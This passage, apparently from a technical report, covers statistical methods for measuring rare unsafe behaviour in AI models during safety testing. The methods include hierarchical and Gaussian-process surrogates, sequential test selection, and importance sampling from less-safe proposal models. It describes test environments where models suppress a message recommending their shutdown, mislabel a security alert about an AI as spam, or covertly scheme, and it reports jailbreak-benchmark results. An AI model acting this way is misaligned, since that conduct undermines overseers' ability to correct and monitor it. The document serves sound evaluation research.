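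Hierarchical models are now part of official guidance on AI testing. At AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) released *HiBayES*, a software package for fitting these models to test results. They recommend it especially for agents, where one attempt at a task can cost hundreds of dollars, and say that partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per test. The US standards agency NIST demonstrated similar models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), hierarchical models give narrower intervals than simple averages when the aim is to generalize to similar questions, but they require more assumptions.

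NIST also used the statistical models to estimate how much of the variation in results came from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on both of two reasoning tasks. On the task about simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about logical fallacies, their performance differed less between questions, but their answers to the same question varied more. In a safety test, the same analysis would help to distinguish a model that misbehaves occasionally on every prompt from one that misbehaves reliably on a few.

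### A large application: twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at AISI, have applied logistic regression to dangerous behaviour on the largest scale so far. They studied "unsanctioned behaviour", their term for actions a model takes on its own against human norms or intentions. They built 11 simulated workplaces, several of them variations on the same scenario. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company shut the assistant down. In another, a spam filter can classify a security alert about an AI system as spam.

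In these environments they varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, in that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal of its own:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the humans threaten to replace or restrict the model
- whether someone will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything
- whether the model's written reasoning is private

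The other six factors were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. For almost every run, the researchers drew the value of each factor at random, independently of the others. This makes it possible to separate the factors' effects with a regression, which would not be possible for threats and goal conflict if threats appeared only in runs that also had a goal conflict.

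They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and a language model judge labelled 21% of them unsanctioned. The regression had the form given above, with 12 effects instead of three. When they analysed several models and environments together, they gave each pair of model and environment its own baseline but used the same effects for all pairs. They used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior distribution for each coefficient and updates it with the data. The prior made odds ratios above about 7 or below about 1/7 unlikely. It also kept the estimates finite when a scaffold or an instruction never produced a failure, a case where the best-fitting coefficient in ordinary logistic regression is minus infinity.

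Four factors had the largest effects: being given a goal, a conflict between that goal and the humans' wishes, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions to act independently or to consult people. Where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. The name of the reasoning tag and whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regression explained. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of that difference came from one environment, where recent Claude models often asked the user to confirm before sending an email. Leaving out four environments where the behaviour could have an innocent explanation greatly reduced the effects of goals and goal conflicts in the more capable half of the models.

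The rates varied widely between environments. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in ten environments and a rate of 30% in the eleventh. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 89% in one environment and zero in another. The results for six models mostly reflected the prior because there was so little evidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran some configurations 30 times each, for a few pairs of model and environment, to estimate how well the best possible predictor could do from the factors alone. On average, a regression that also included details specific to each environment captured roughly half of what the factors could explain. A regression on the 12 factors alone often captured much less. They did little testing for interactions, though one exploratory test found nothing significant and they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects. That may be true of sentences added to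 a prompt, but the scaffold results in the previous section give little reason to expect it of scaffolds.

### Circular analysis

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their environments, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they edited the environments, sometimes about a dozen times, until it appeared. They warn that this can produce false effects, a problem known as circular analysis.

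Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the model faces a threat, and runs each 50 times. The true unsafe rate is 2% in every version, with or without the threat. There is still an 80% chance that at least one version shows three or more failures, a rate of 6% or higher. If the tester then removes the threat from that version and gets one failure in another 50 runs, the threat will appear to have at least tripled the rate, even though the high first count was due to chance.

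To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their edits on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so an edit had to raise the rate across many conditions, not only in the one where they expected trouble. Some bias may remain because the draws favoured conditions they thought dangerous. For example, 75% of runs had a goal conflict. They consider their comparisons between factors fairly safe from this bias. But the baseline rates come from environments that the researchers tuned to produce failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. A team that uses these odds ratios would have to measure its own baseline.

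Selection may affect other studies more. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on 400 scenarios for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the agent's users do not share. They varied the goal, the pressure on the agent, hints about how to pursue the goal, and oversight. Giving the agent a long-term goal had the strongest effect. But when they collected the scenarios, every trial run included a goal and a light hint, and they kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed. This favoured scenarios that produce scheming when a goal is present, so part of the drop in scheming when they removed the goal may be the same return to normal as in the example.

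### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process needs only a measure of how similar two settings are, whereas logistic regression needs someone to name the factors in advance. The model treats the unknown log-odds at all settings as jointly normal random variables. The prior mean at setting s is μ(s), and the covariance between the log-odds at s and s′ is k(s, s′), where the function k is called the kernel. A high covariance means that if the log-odds at s turn out higher than expected, the log-odds at s′ probably are too.

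For the team's settings, a natural kernel multiplies one similarity for each part of the setting:

k(s, s′) = v × exp(−d²/2a²) × exp(−(T − T′)²/2c²) × r × q

Here v is the prior variance, T and T′ are the temperatures, and d is the distance between the embeddings of the two prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lengths a and c set how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The factor r is 1 if the two settings have the same scaffold and a smaller number, such as 0.3, if they do not, and q does the same for tool access. Because the parts multiply, a run is informative about another setting only if every part is similar. Adding the parts instead would be closer to a regression without interactions. The software usually estimates a, c, r and q from the data.

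After some tests, the prediction at an untested setting s is again a normal distribution, with mean m(s) and variance V(s):

m(s) = μ(s) + k(s, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

V(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, X) K⁻¹ k(X, s)

X stands for the tested settings and y for their results. K is the matrix of covariances among the tested settings, with the measurement noise variance added along its diagonal. The predicted mean at an untested setting is the prior guess plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and the prior guesses at the tested settings. The predicted variance is the prior variance minus a reduction that is largest near the tested settings.

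Suppose the team expects a rate of about 1% (log-odds of −4.6), with a prior variance of 2.25. It then tests only one setting and measures a rate of 10% (log-odds of −2.2) in about 45 runs, which gives a noise variance of about 0.25. For a setting whose correlation with the tested one is 0.9, such as the same prompt at a neighbouring temperature, the predicted log-odds move 0.9 × 2.25/(2.25 + 0.25) = 0.81 of the way from the expected value to the measured one. They rise to −2.65, a rate of 6.6%, with a 95% range from 1.5% to 25%. For a setting with a correlation of 0.1, the predicted rate is 1.2% and the range is almost as wide as before the test.

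These formulas assume normally distributed noise, but a single run gives only a yes or no. The usual adjustment keeps the Gaussian process for the log-odds and treats each run as a coin toss with the corresponding probability. The prediction then has no exact formula, so the software approximates it, for example by finding the most probable log-odds and fitting a normal distribution around them. The alternative is to code the results as ones and zeros and treat them as ordinary noisy measurements of the rate. That keeps the formulas exact, but it can predict negative rates, and it assumes the same noise level everywhere. The true noise depends on the rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 at a rate of 50% and about 0.03 at 1 in 1,000.

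Some researchers have asked a language model to make such predictions from a few data points. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) found that the model's answers changed with the wording of the request and the order of the evidence, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives the same final prediction regardless of the order.

### Borrowing from earlier models

A Gaussian process that starts without knowledge has to use test runs to learn which prompts are risky. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, takes that knowledge from models that others have already tested. If earlier models have answered the same questions, their average score on each question serves as its prior mean. The covariance between two questions comes from whether the models that failed one also tended to fail the other. When the new model fails a question, the predicted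 chance of failure rises for every question that earlier models tended to fail together with that one.

Huang and colleagues use Bayesian quadrature to estimate an average. The model treats the scores as jointly normal, so their weighted average is normal too. Its mean is the weighted average of the predictions m(s), and its variance is the weighted sum of the remaining covariances between all pairs of settings. The estimated average can therefore be accurate even when the individual predictions are poor, as long as their errors are not strongly correlated. The method picks each test to reduce the variance of the average as much as possible, and treats the results as ordinary noisy measurements. Huang and colleagues also tried the coin-toss version, which was often less accurate, though they say it needs more work.

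They tested the method with 16 models and nine benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the version that used other models' scores often needed one or two tests to get within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true error rate. Other methods, including random sampling, needed 8 to 65 times as many. The table shows their average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash over all nine benchmarks, with a budget of 1% of each benchmark, or 7 to 20 tests.

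| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.7 |
| Gaussian process, standard embeddings | 10.6 |
| Gaussian process, embeddings tuned on earlier results | 7.3 |
| Gaussian process, other models' scores, random tests | 2.7 |
| Gaussian process, other models' scores, chosen tests | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the other models' scores, and a smaller part from choosing the tests well. The two versions that judged similarity from the text of the questions did no better on average than random sampling. The table covers one target model, and the results for chosen tests come from single runs, which makes small differences unreliable.

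The same Gaussian process can also guide a search for failures. Huang and colleagues estimate the failure region as the set of inputs whose predicted score, with an allowance for uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. When they used this method to select questions from a fixed pool, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the selected questions on a yes-or-no reasoning benchmark, compared with 17% of random ones. On school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. They also had a second language model write new questions based on the likely failures. GPT-5 failed up to 18.9% of the new reasoning questions, compared with 5.1% of those written without guidance.

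In the reasoning tests, a failure is a wrong answer. In the four safety datasets, the models rated images or other people's text, and a failure is a disagreement with human raters. None of these failures is a dangerous action. The error rates are also high enough that a dozen tests usually contain some failures.

An error of one percentage point is small if the rate is 20%, but it is 100 times the rate if the rate is 1 in 10,000. For any model with a rate below 1%, a tester could report zero without running a single test and still be within one point. The experiments give no reason to expect a 65-fold reduction in runs to carry over to rare behaviour. If it did, the million runs that direct sampling needs for a rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall to about 15,000. At that rate, 6,000 runs have a 55% chance of containing no failures, and a surrogate fitted only to safe runs cannot learn which settings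 are more dangerous.

A prior learned from other models can also hide new kinds of failure, which a safety team most needs to notice. Suppose every earlier model refused a certain harmful request. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, that request then has a prior mean of zero and zero covariance with every prompt, including itself. The Gaussian process therefore predicts a rate of zero for the new model with complete confidence. Observing a failure would not change the prediction, because the failure would be treated as noise. Adding some independent variance for every prompt would fix this, but it would also reduce the amount of testing saved.

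### Where predictions break down

A surrogate is least reliable where the new setting differs from the tested ones in some way that the data never showed.

Predictions can fail where the rate changes abruptly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined rare errors by varying the names, places and numbers in templates for mathematics problems. The errors were spread evenly over names and places, but for some of the numbers they were concentrated at a few values. A smooth kernel fitted to the neighbouring values would predict a low error rate at those values. Adding a tool can cause a similar jump in the rate of dangerous behaviour.

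The rate on an untested scaffold is even harder to predict. Logistic regression has no coefficient for that scaffold. A hierarchical model can treat it as one more draw from the distribution of scaffold effects, but the team has only four scaffolds to estimate that distribution from, however many runs it makes on each. Suppose the four rates average 1% and their log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. Even if the team knew all four rates exactly, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth would run from 0.03% to 26%. Järviniemi and colleagues faced the same limit with environments. They considered a fuller hierarchical model in which a large sample from one environment would count as a single data point about an AI model's general sensitivity to a factor, but concluded that this would require many more environments than they could build.

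Embeddings can also mislead, because a request and a rewording of it may have very different unsafe rates despite having nearly the same meaning, as Lee and colleagues found with their chemistry requests. An embedding that captures only the topic would place the two versions very close together. Still, Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used embeddings to group similar prompts within a hierarchical model and reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to attack.

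Lastly, predictions can fail when a new model behaves unlike its predecessors. When Huang and colleagues predicted GPT-3.5 Turbo's results from other, mostly newer models, their best method did worse than random sampling on four of the seven benchmarks. A badly chosen pair of source models could make the error up to 100 times larger than with the best pair. As a safeguard, they group models by their scores on other benchmarks and use only those in the same group as the target. If the group has fewer than three models, the method abstains. This grouping requires earlier scores from the target model, and when there were none, they used all the source models.

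Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from one model to another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared four models at several temperatures. The failure rate hardly changed for three of them, but it fell for GPT-OSS 20B as the temperature rose. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, irrelevant material in the environment made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. A team can use earlier models to decide which factors to include, but it should estimate the size of each effect on the new model.

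No published study appears to have fitted one surrogate to prompts, sampling parameters, scaffolds and tools together. Järviniemi and colleagues ran every model at temperature 1. Ruan and colleagues used scenarios with many different tools but varied neither the temperature nor the scaffold, and Gringras concentrated on scaffolds. Little is therefore known about how strongly the four parts of a setting interact. The team can test its surrogate by leaving out all the runs from one scaffold, predicting them from the other three, and repeating this for each scaffold. Leaving out runs at random would be too easy a test, because the remaining runs would include nearly identical settings.

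## How should the next test be chosen?

If the team with 12,000 settings fixes all 6,000 runs in advance, it will spend many of them on settings that already look safe. A *sequential design* avoids some of this waste by choosing each test in the light of the results so far. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Run an initial set of tests spread widely over the settings.
2. Fit the surrogate model to all the results.
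3. Score each candidate setting with an *acquisition rule*, a formula for how useful a run there would be.
4. Run the setting with the highest score and add the result to the data.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the estimate is precise enough or the budget has run out.

The best test for estimating an average is rarely the best one for finding the edge of a failure region, so each goal has its own rule for choosing the next test, called an acquisition rule.

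### Rules for an average

To estimate an average, the tester can pick the run that most reduces the variance of the estimate. Let C(s, s′) be the surrogate's current covariance between the rates at s and s′, and σ² the noise variance of a single run. With w(s′) as the weights in the reference distribution, a run at s reduces the variance of the estimated average by

[Σ w(s′) C(s′, s)]² / (C(s, s) + σ²)

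where the sum covers all settings s′. A setting scores well if it resembles many others that carry a lot of weight. Huang and colleagues chose tests by variance reduction of this kind in ProEval.

Sorokin and Rao (2023) point out in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* that the remaining variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the tests are, not on their outcomes. If the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the team could therefore choose every test before starting and lose nothing. Choosing tests one at a time helps only if the results change the kernel or the noise level. Yes-or-no results do change the noise level, because the noise variance p(1 − p) depends on the rate being estimated.

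### Rules for the edge of a failure region

To map a failure region, the team only needs to know which side of the threshold τ each setting is on. If τ is 5%, a setting with a rate of about 40% needs no further runs. In 2005, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed the straddle rule:

score = 1.96 × standard deviation − |predicted rate − τ|

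The table applies it to three settings with a 5% threshold. All figures except the probabilities are in percentage points.

| Setting | Predicted rate | Standard deviation | Probability of being on the wrong side | Straddle score | Expected feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | almost 0 | −2.0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 37% | +4.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 37% | +0.5 | 0.4 |

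The team runs setting 2. Setting 1 has a negative score because the threshold lies outside its 95% interval. (The example uses percentage points for simplicity. In practice the team would apply the rule to log-odds.)

Setting 3 is just as likely as setting 2 to be on the wrong side of the threshold, but its rate is already known precisely, so another run would change little. A rule based only on the probability of misclassification ranks the two equally. Bryan and colleagues found that such rules tend to concentrate tests near the first part of the boundary found. On a wavy two-dimensional function, the straddle rule classified 99% of points correctly after about 106 tests, compared with 617 for random choice. Choosing by entropy, which ranks points in the same order as the probability of misclassification, had not reached 99% after 10,000 tests. On a four-dimensional function, the straddle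 rule took 1,265 tests to reach a target of 95%, and random choice took 6,254. Each test returned the function's value, which is far more informative than a yes or no.

Expected feasibility, which Sorokin and Rao credit to Bichon and colleagues (2008), is the average of max(0, 2 × standard deviation − |rate − τ|) over the surrogate's predictive distribution. It ranks the three settings in the same order.

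Both rules consider only the candidate itself, although a test can also settle the status of many similar settings. Stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues introduced in 2012, takes this into account. If π(s) is the probability that setting s is above the threshold, the expected number of misclassified settings is

Σ min(π(s), 1 − π(s))

For each candidate setting, the software calculates how much a run there would reduce this sum on average, then picks the candidate with the largest expected reduction. It therefore picks an uncertain setting with fifty close neighbours over an equally uncertain one with none.

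### Rules for the worst prompts

Thompson sampling suits a search for the prompt with the highest unsafe rate. For each prompt, the software draws a plausible unsafe rate from a distribution based on that prompt's results so far, and the team then runs the prompt with the highest draw. A prompt with no failures in 30 runs will rarely get the highest draw, but one with a single failure in five runs often will. As results accumulate, the runs concentrate on the few prompts that could still have the highest rate.

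A rule can also combine a search for particular cases with learning about the whole space. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) test autonomous systems such as firefighting drones and power-grid controllers. One Gaussian process predicts measurable outcomes, such as fire damage, from the scenario. Another predicts how a stakeholder would judge those outcomes. GPT-4o stands in for the stakeholder by comparing pairs. Each scenario's score is the sum of the expected information about the outcomes, the expected information about the judgement, and the predicted judgement. Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many optimal test cases as other methods and covering 1.25 times as much of the search space. These figures measure success at finding scenarios that fit the stakeholder's criteria, so they are little evidence of how accurately the method would estimate a rate.

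### Repeating a setting or trying a new one

A single run at a setting shows only whether the model behaved dangerously that time, so the team must keep deciding whether to repeat a setting or move to another. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts produce the tested behavior at a rate above a threshold. A prompt with probability π of being above the threshold contributes π(1 − π) to the variance of that count. They next run the prompt whose contribution they expect to fall the most.

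Suppose every setting has an unsafe rate of either 1% or 20%, one setting in ten is of the dangerous kind, and results at one setting reveal nothing about the others. The rule then gives these values:

| Results so far at the setting | Probability that it is dangerous | Expected drop from one more run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.0104 |
| 1 clean run | 8% | 0.0083 |
| 10 clean runs | 1% | 0.0005 |
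| 1 failure | 69% | 0.0137 |
| 1 failure, then 1 clean run | 64% | 0.0166 |
| 2 failures | 98% | 0.0001 |

The team would run each new setting once and move on if the run was clean. After a failure, it would keep testing that setting, usually until another failure confirmed the danger or 15 clean runs in a row made the setting look no worse than an untested one.

This is efficient for counting dangerous settings but poor for finding them all. A setting with a 20% rate gives a clean first run four times out of five. With 12,000 settings and 6,000 runs, the team would never retest a setting, so it would miss 80% of the dangerous settings it tried. It can do better only if the surrogate can use results from one setting to predict behavior in another.

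Settings close to the threshold cause the opposite problem, because they can use up almost any number of runs without a clear result. If the true rate is 4% and the threshold is 5%, it takes about 1,500 runs, a quarter of the team's budget, for the 95% interval to exclude the threshold. The team should decide in advance how close to the threshold counts as borderline, and label those settings borderline rather than keep testing them.

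Yes-or-no outcomes also complicate rules that look ahead, such as stepwise uncertainty reduction. With ordinary noisy measurements, the variance after the next test is known before the test. With a yes or no, it depends on the answer, and the updated Gaussian process has no exact formula. Researchers in psychophysics, who study how people perceive physical stimuli, face this problem when they look for the faintest sound a listener can detect. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, found that the updated probability of being below the threshold can still be computed exactly, given the usual normal approximation to the surrogate's current state. For a setting q after an unsafe run at s, it is

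P(q is below τ and the run at s is unsafe) / P(the run at s is unsafe)

The numerator is the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below given limits, which software can compute quickly. A similar formula applies to a clean run. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected benefit of the run.

In simulations, Letham and colleagues found that good maps in many dimensions required looking ahead to how each test would affect estimates across the whole space. Look-ahead rules based only on the effect at the tested point tended to pick points at the edges of the space, as the straddle rule does.

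Psychophysicists typically look for the stimulus that people detect 50% or 75% of the time, where each answer is informative. If an outcome has probability p, one run gives p(1 − p) units of information about its log-odds, which is 0.19 at a rate of 75%, 0.05 at 5% and 0.001 at 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.1%, a tester would need nearly 200 times as many runs as at 75% to measure the log-odds equally well.

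### A trial on four benchmarks

Kher and colleagues tested two versions of their rule on language models. The greedy version calculates the expected drop using the current average estimate of each prompt's rate, while the other uses a randomly drawn rate, as in Thompson sampling. They compared both with round-robin testing, which goes through all the prompts in order. Each prompt's rate has its own independent distribution, so testing one prompt doesn't change the estimates for the others.

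The benchmarks were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 80 questions on which a judge compared the answers of two models, 15 simulated household tasks and 27 questions that required web searches. The last two involved agents. To save money, the researchers generated a pool of replies for each prompt (20 for the agent tasks and at least 100 for the others) and simulated 1,000 testing sessions by drawing replies from these pools.

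At its full budget, round-robin testing used 15 runs per prompt for the agents and 50 for the others. The greedy version matched its error with 40% fewer runs on the web searches, 47% fewer on the household tasks and 48% fewer on the model comparison. It was also slightly more efficient than the version with random draws.

On JailbreakBench, the greedy version saved nothing. The threshold was a 95% refusal rate, and GPT-4o mini refused almost all of the requests nearly every time. Every prompt needed many runs to confirm that it was above the threshold, so choosing between prompts could help little. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 80% or less, a few runs were enough for most prompts, and the saving rose to between 54% and 84%. The lack of saving at the 95% threshold matters for safety testing, where a team will often have a strict threshold and a model that nearly always behaves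 well.

The savings also depend on the reference value used to measure error. Kher and colleagues used the estimate they would have reached with every reply in the pool. By that measure, the error of round-robin testing after ten runs per prompt was 3.4 times that of the greedy version on the web searches and 3.0 times on the household tasks. When they instead used a count of the prompts whose observed success rate was above the threshold, without any prior distribution, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. That count is noisy with 20 replies per prompt. Still, the experiment mainly shows that the method reaches its own final estimate sooner, and there is little evidence that it gets closer to the true number on the agent tasks.

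### Unequal costs and parallel runs

An agent run can cost many times as much as a chat run. If the score is an expected reduction in variance or in misclassified settings, the team can divide it by the cost of the run. Suppose an agent run would reduce the variance by 4 units and costs $2, while a chat run would reduce it by 1 unit and costs $0.10. The chat run gives 10 units per dollar and the agent run gives 2.

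Dividing a run's score by its cost does not work for the straddle rule, because the rule's scores can be negative. A score of −2.0 at a cost of $2 becomes −1.0, so a useless run looks better because it is expensive. Parashar and colleagues define a cost for each query and a total budget, but none of the three terms in their score includes the cost.

Testers usually run many agents at once, and waiting for each result before choosing the next setting would waste time. Running the 100 highest-scoring settings works poorly because they may be nearly identical. Sorokin and Rao instead draw each batch at random, with probabilities proportional to the chance that the surrogate misclassifies a point. This puts more tests in regions where the surrogate is uncertain, while still spreading them across all such regions. Another option is to pick one setting, update the surrogate as if the run had already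 returned its predicted result, and then pick the next.

### How much of the budget should go to the surrogate

In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) argue against using every run to improve the surrogate and then taking the failure probability from it. They estimate how likely an engineering design is to fail under randomly varying conditions, using simulations that always give the same output for the same input. In a two-dimensional example, the estimate was about as good after 100 tests as after 150. Points that the surrogate still misclassified also caused errors in the final estimate.

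They therefore split the budget. They draw a large fixed sample of conditions, often millions, and use the surrogate to predict which will fail. While searching for the edge of the failure region, they recompute the predicted share of failures after every ten tests. They stop searching when two changes in a row are smaller than the standard error for a sample of that size. They also require at least ten observed failures, since an estimate that stays at zero would otherwise look stable.

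The remaining tests go to the conditions in the sample whose classification is most uncertain. The final estimate uses the simulator's result for each of these and the surrogate's prediction for all the others. Booth and Renganathan tried this on four test functions with failure probabilities between 1 and 43 in 100,000 and budgets of 150 to 600 tests. In all but the simplest case, it was more accurate than using every test on the edge. On a simulated aircraft wing, two independent attempts with 500 tests each gave failure probabilities of 33.7 and 34.3 in 100,000.

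A language model's output varies between runs, so one unsafe run does not show that a setting's unsafe rate exceeds the 5% threshold. Booth and Renganathan say that their final estimate should not use noisy results in this way and that repeated tests may then be crucial. The team can still use the general plan. Once the map stops changing, the team can spend its remaining runs on repeated tests of the doubtful settings with the most weight.

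Sorokin and Rao provide a different stopping rule, based on a 95% interval for the size of the failure region. The interval's half-width is 20 times the average probability of misclassification. To know the size to within one percentage point, the team would need to reduce that average to 0.05%, or about six misclassified settings out of 12,000. The rule is cautious, and in their examples, which also had no noise, the actual error was usually at most a tenth of the half-width. However, they warn that the results depend heavily on the kernel.

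Importance sampling means drawing tests from a distribution in which failures are common and then reweighting the results. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same tests to improve both this distribution and the surrogate, instead of working in two stages. After each batch of five tests, the method draws new ones with probability roughly proportional to w(s)π(s)^0.97, where w(s) is the probability of s in everyday use and π(s) is the surrogate's estimate of the probability that s produces a failure. A slowly shrinking share of tests comes directly from w, so that the search can still find failure regions the surrogate has missed.

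For a rotating shaft with a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, the method's estimate was close to the true value after fewer than 100 tests. Direct sampling would need about 21 million tests for a relative error of 10%. In the 2025 experiments, importance sampling in a separate second stage had given the most variable estimates of all the methods. But the 2026 comparison leaves out the two-stage method that did best in 2025, so it doesn't show which of these two methods is better.

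The estimate's correction for the surrogate's errors may also be unreliable, because those errors are measured at the tested points. A surrogate that passes exactly through its training data has no errors there, so the correction can be zero even if the surrogate is badly wrong elsewhere. Sorokin and Rao warn more generally that using the same tests to design the sampling distribution and to compute the estimate introduces bias. And the method assumes continuous inputs, whereas scaffolds and tool access are discrete.

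### When random sampling does as well

Adaptive choice gains little when the goal is an average and the groups of settings have similar rates. In stratified sampling, the team gives each of its 12 combinations of scaffold and tool access a fixed share of the runs. If the combinations are weighted equally, the ideal share for each is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its rate of dangerous behavior. If half the combinations have a rate of 0.5% and half have 2%, the ideal shares save only about 10% of the runs compared with equal shares. If one combination has a rate of 10% and the other eleven have 0.2%, they save about 53%. In practice, the team would save less because it has to use some runs to find the risky combination.

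When failures are very rare, an acquisition rule depends entirely on the surrogate's starting assumptions until the first failures appear. Booth and Renganathan trained a surrogate on a random sample of ordinary conditions and then refined it adaptively. The sample contained too few points near the failure region, and the later tests never made up for this.

The theoretical case for adaptive sampling is also mixed when outcomes are noisy. According to *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, adaptive sampling provably beats random sampling if the noise is bounded, but earlier theory had not established whether it has any advantage if the noise is unbounded. The bounded case resembles an unsafe rate that jumps from 1% to 20% at the edge of the failure region, where a few dozen runs are enough to classify a setting on either side. If the rate instead rises gradually through 5%, the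 settings near 5% matter most for the map and are also the hardest to classify.

A wrong surrogate can make adaptive testing worse than random testing, because the team then avoids settings that the surrogate wrongly predicts are safe. The team can protect itself by drawing some runs at random from the reference distribution throughout testing. With 1,500 of its 6,000 runs drawn this way, it could estimate an average failure rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, without relying on the surrogate. It should compute this average from the random runs alone, since the acquisition rule is designed to select unusual settings. If the random runs turn up failures where the surrogate predicted almost none, the team knows that the surrogate is wrong.

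## How can a rare failure be measured at one fixed setting?

Suppose the team has run one harmful request 300 times in a plain chat window and seen no unsafe reply. The prompt, temperature, scaffold and tools stay the same, so only the random choice of tokens varies between runs. The unsafe rate is probably below 1%, but it could be 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. For very small rates, some methods need far fewer runs than direct sampling. Several of them rely on the fact that anyone who has the model's weights can compute the exact probability of any reply, including one the model would almost never write.

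### Importance sampling

Call the model under test the target, and let P(y) be the probability that it writes reply y at this setting. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge marks y as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The unsafe rate is the total probability of all unsafe replies:

p = Σ P(y) h(y)

Here importance sampling draws replies from a second model, called the proposal, which misbehaves more often and writes y with probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

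p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the proposal. The tester therefore draws n replies from the proposal, gives each one the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), and computes

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ)

Each term in this sum has expected value p, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can generate every unsafe reply that the target can. P(y) must account for the setting's temperature and any top-k or top-p cut-off, since these change the probability of each reply.

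Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the proposal produces each unsafe reply 5,000 times as often as the target does. Half of the proposal's replies are then unsafe, each with a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 samples the tester sees about 250 unsafe replies, so the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is 4.5%. Direct sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise.

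The ideal proposal would write only unsafe replies, in the same proportions as the target: Q(y) = P(y)h(y)/p. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown rate, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts that correspond to the two requirements. If r is the share of the proposal's replies that are unsafe, and D is the variance of the weights among those replies divided by the square of their mean, then

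relative standard error = √((1 − r + D)/(nr))

When the proposal is the target itself, r equals p and D is zero, so the formula reduces to the one for direct sampling. A good proposal greatly increases r while keeping D small.

### How a stable estimate can be wrong

A large D can be hard to notice. Suppose the target bluntly complies with the request in 1 run out of 100,000 and complies within a fictional story in 9 out of 100,000, for a total failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The proposal complies bluntly half the time but writes the story only once in 100,000 replies, so each blunt reply has a weight of 0.00002 and each story has a weight of 9.

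In 500 samples, the proposal will probably produce no story, and the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. In about one of every 200 such sets of samples, a single story appears and raises the estimate to 1.8%, which is 180 times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the method is unbiased, but no single estimate is close to the true rate. The standard error is nearly three times that of direct sampling with the same number of samples.

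The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, computed here over the unsafe replies:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If k unsafe replies all have the same weight, the effective sample size equals k. If 99 replies have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 99, it is only about 4, because one reply dominates the estimate. But in the example, a tester who sees no story has about 250 unsafe replies with identical weights, so the effective sample size is about 250, the highest possible for that many replies, even though the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. Yang and colleagues warn that failures missing from the sample can make the true D arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

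Another common check, that the weights of all replies, safe and unsafe, average 1, would also pass, because the missing stories account for only 0.00009 of the total. A low effective sample size is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a high one is weak evidence that there is none. Repeating the estimate with proposals built in different ways is a better precaution, because they are less likely to all miss the same failures.

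### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same 313 harmful requests they had used for repeated sampling. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply, and adds the other four models to the earlier result for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
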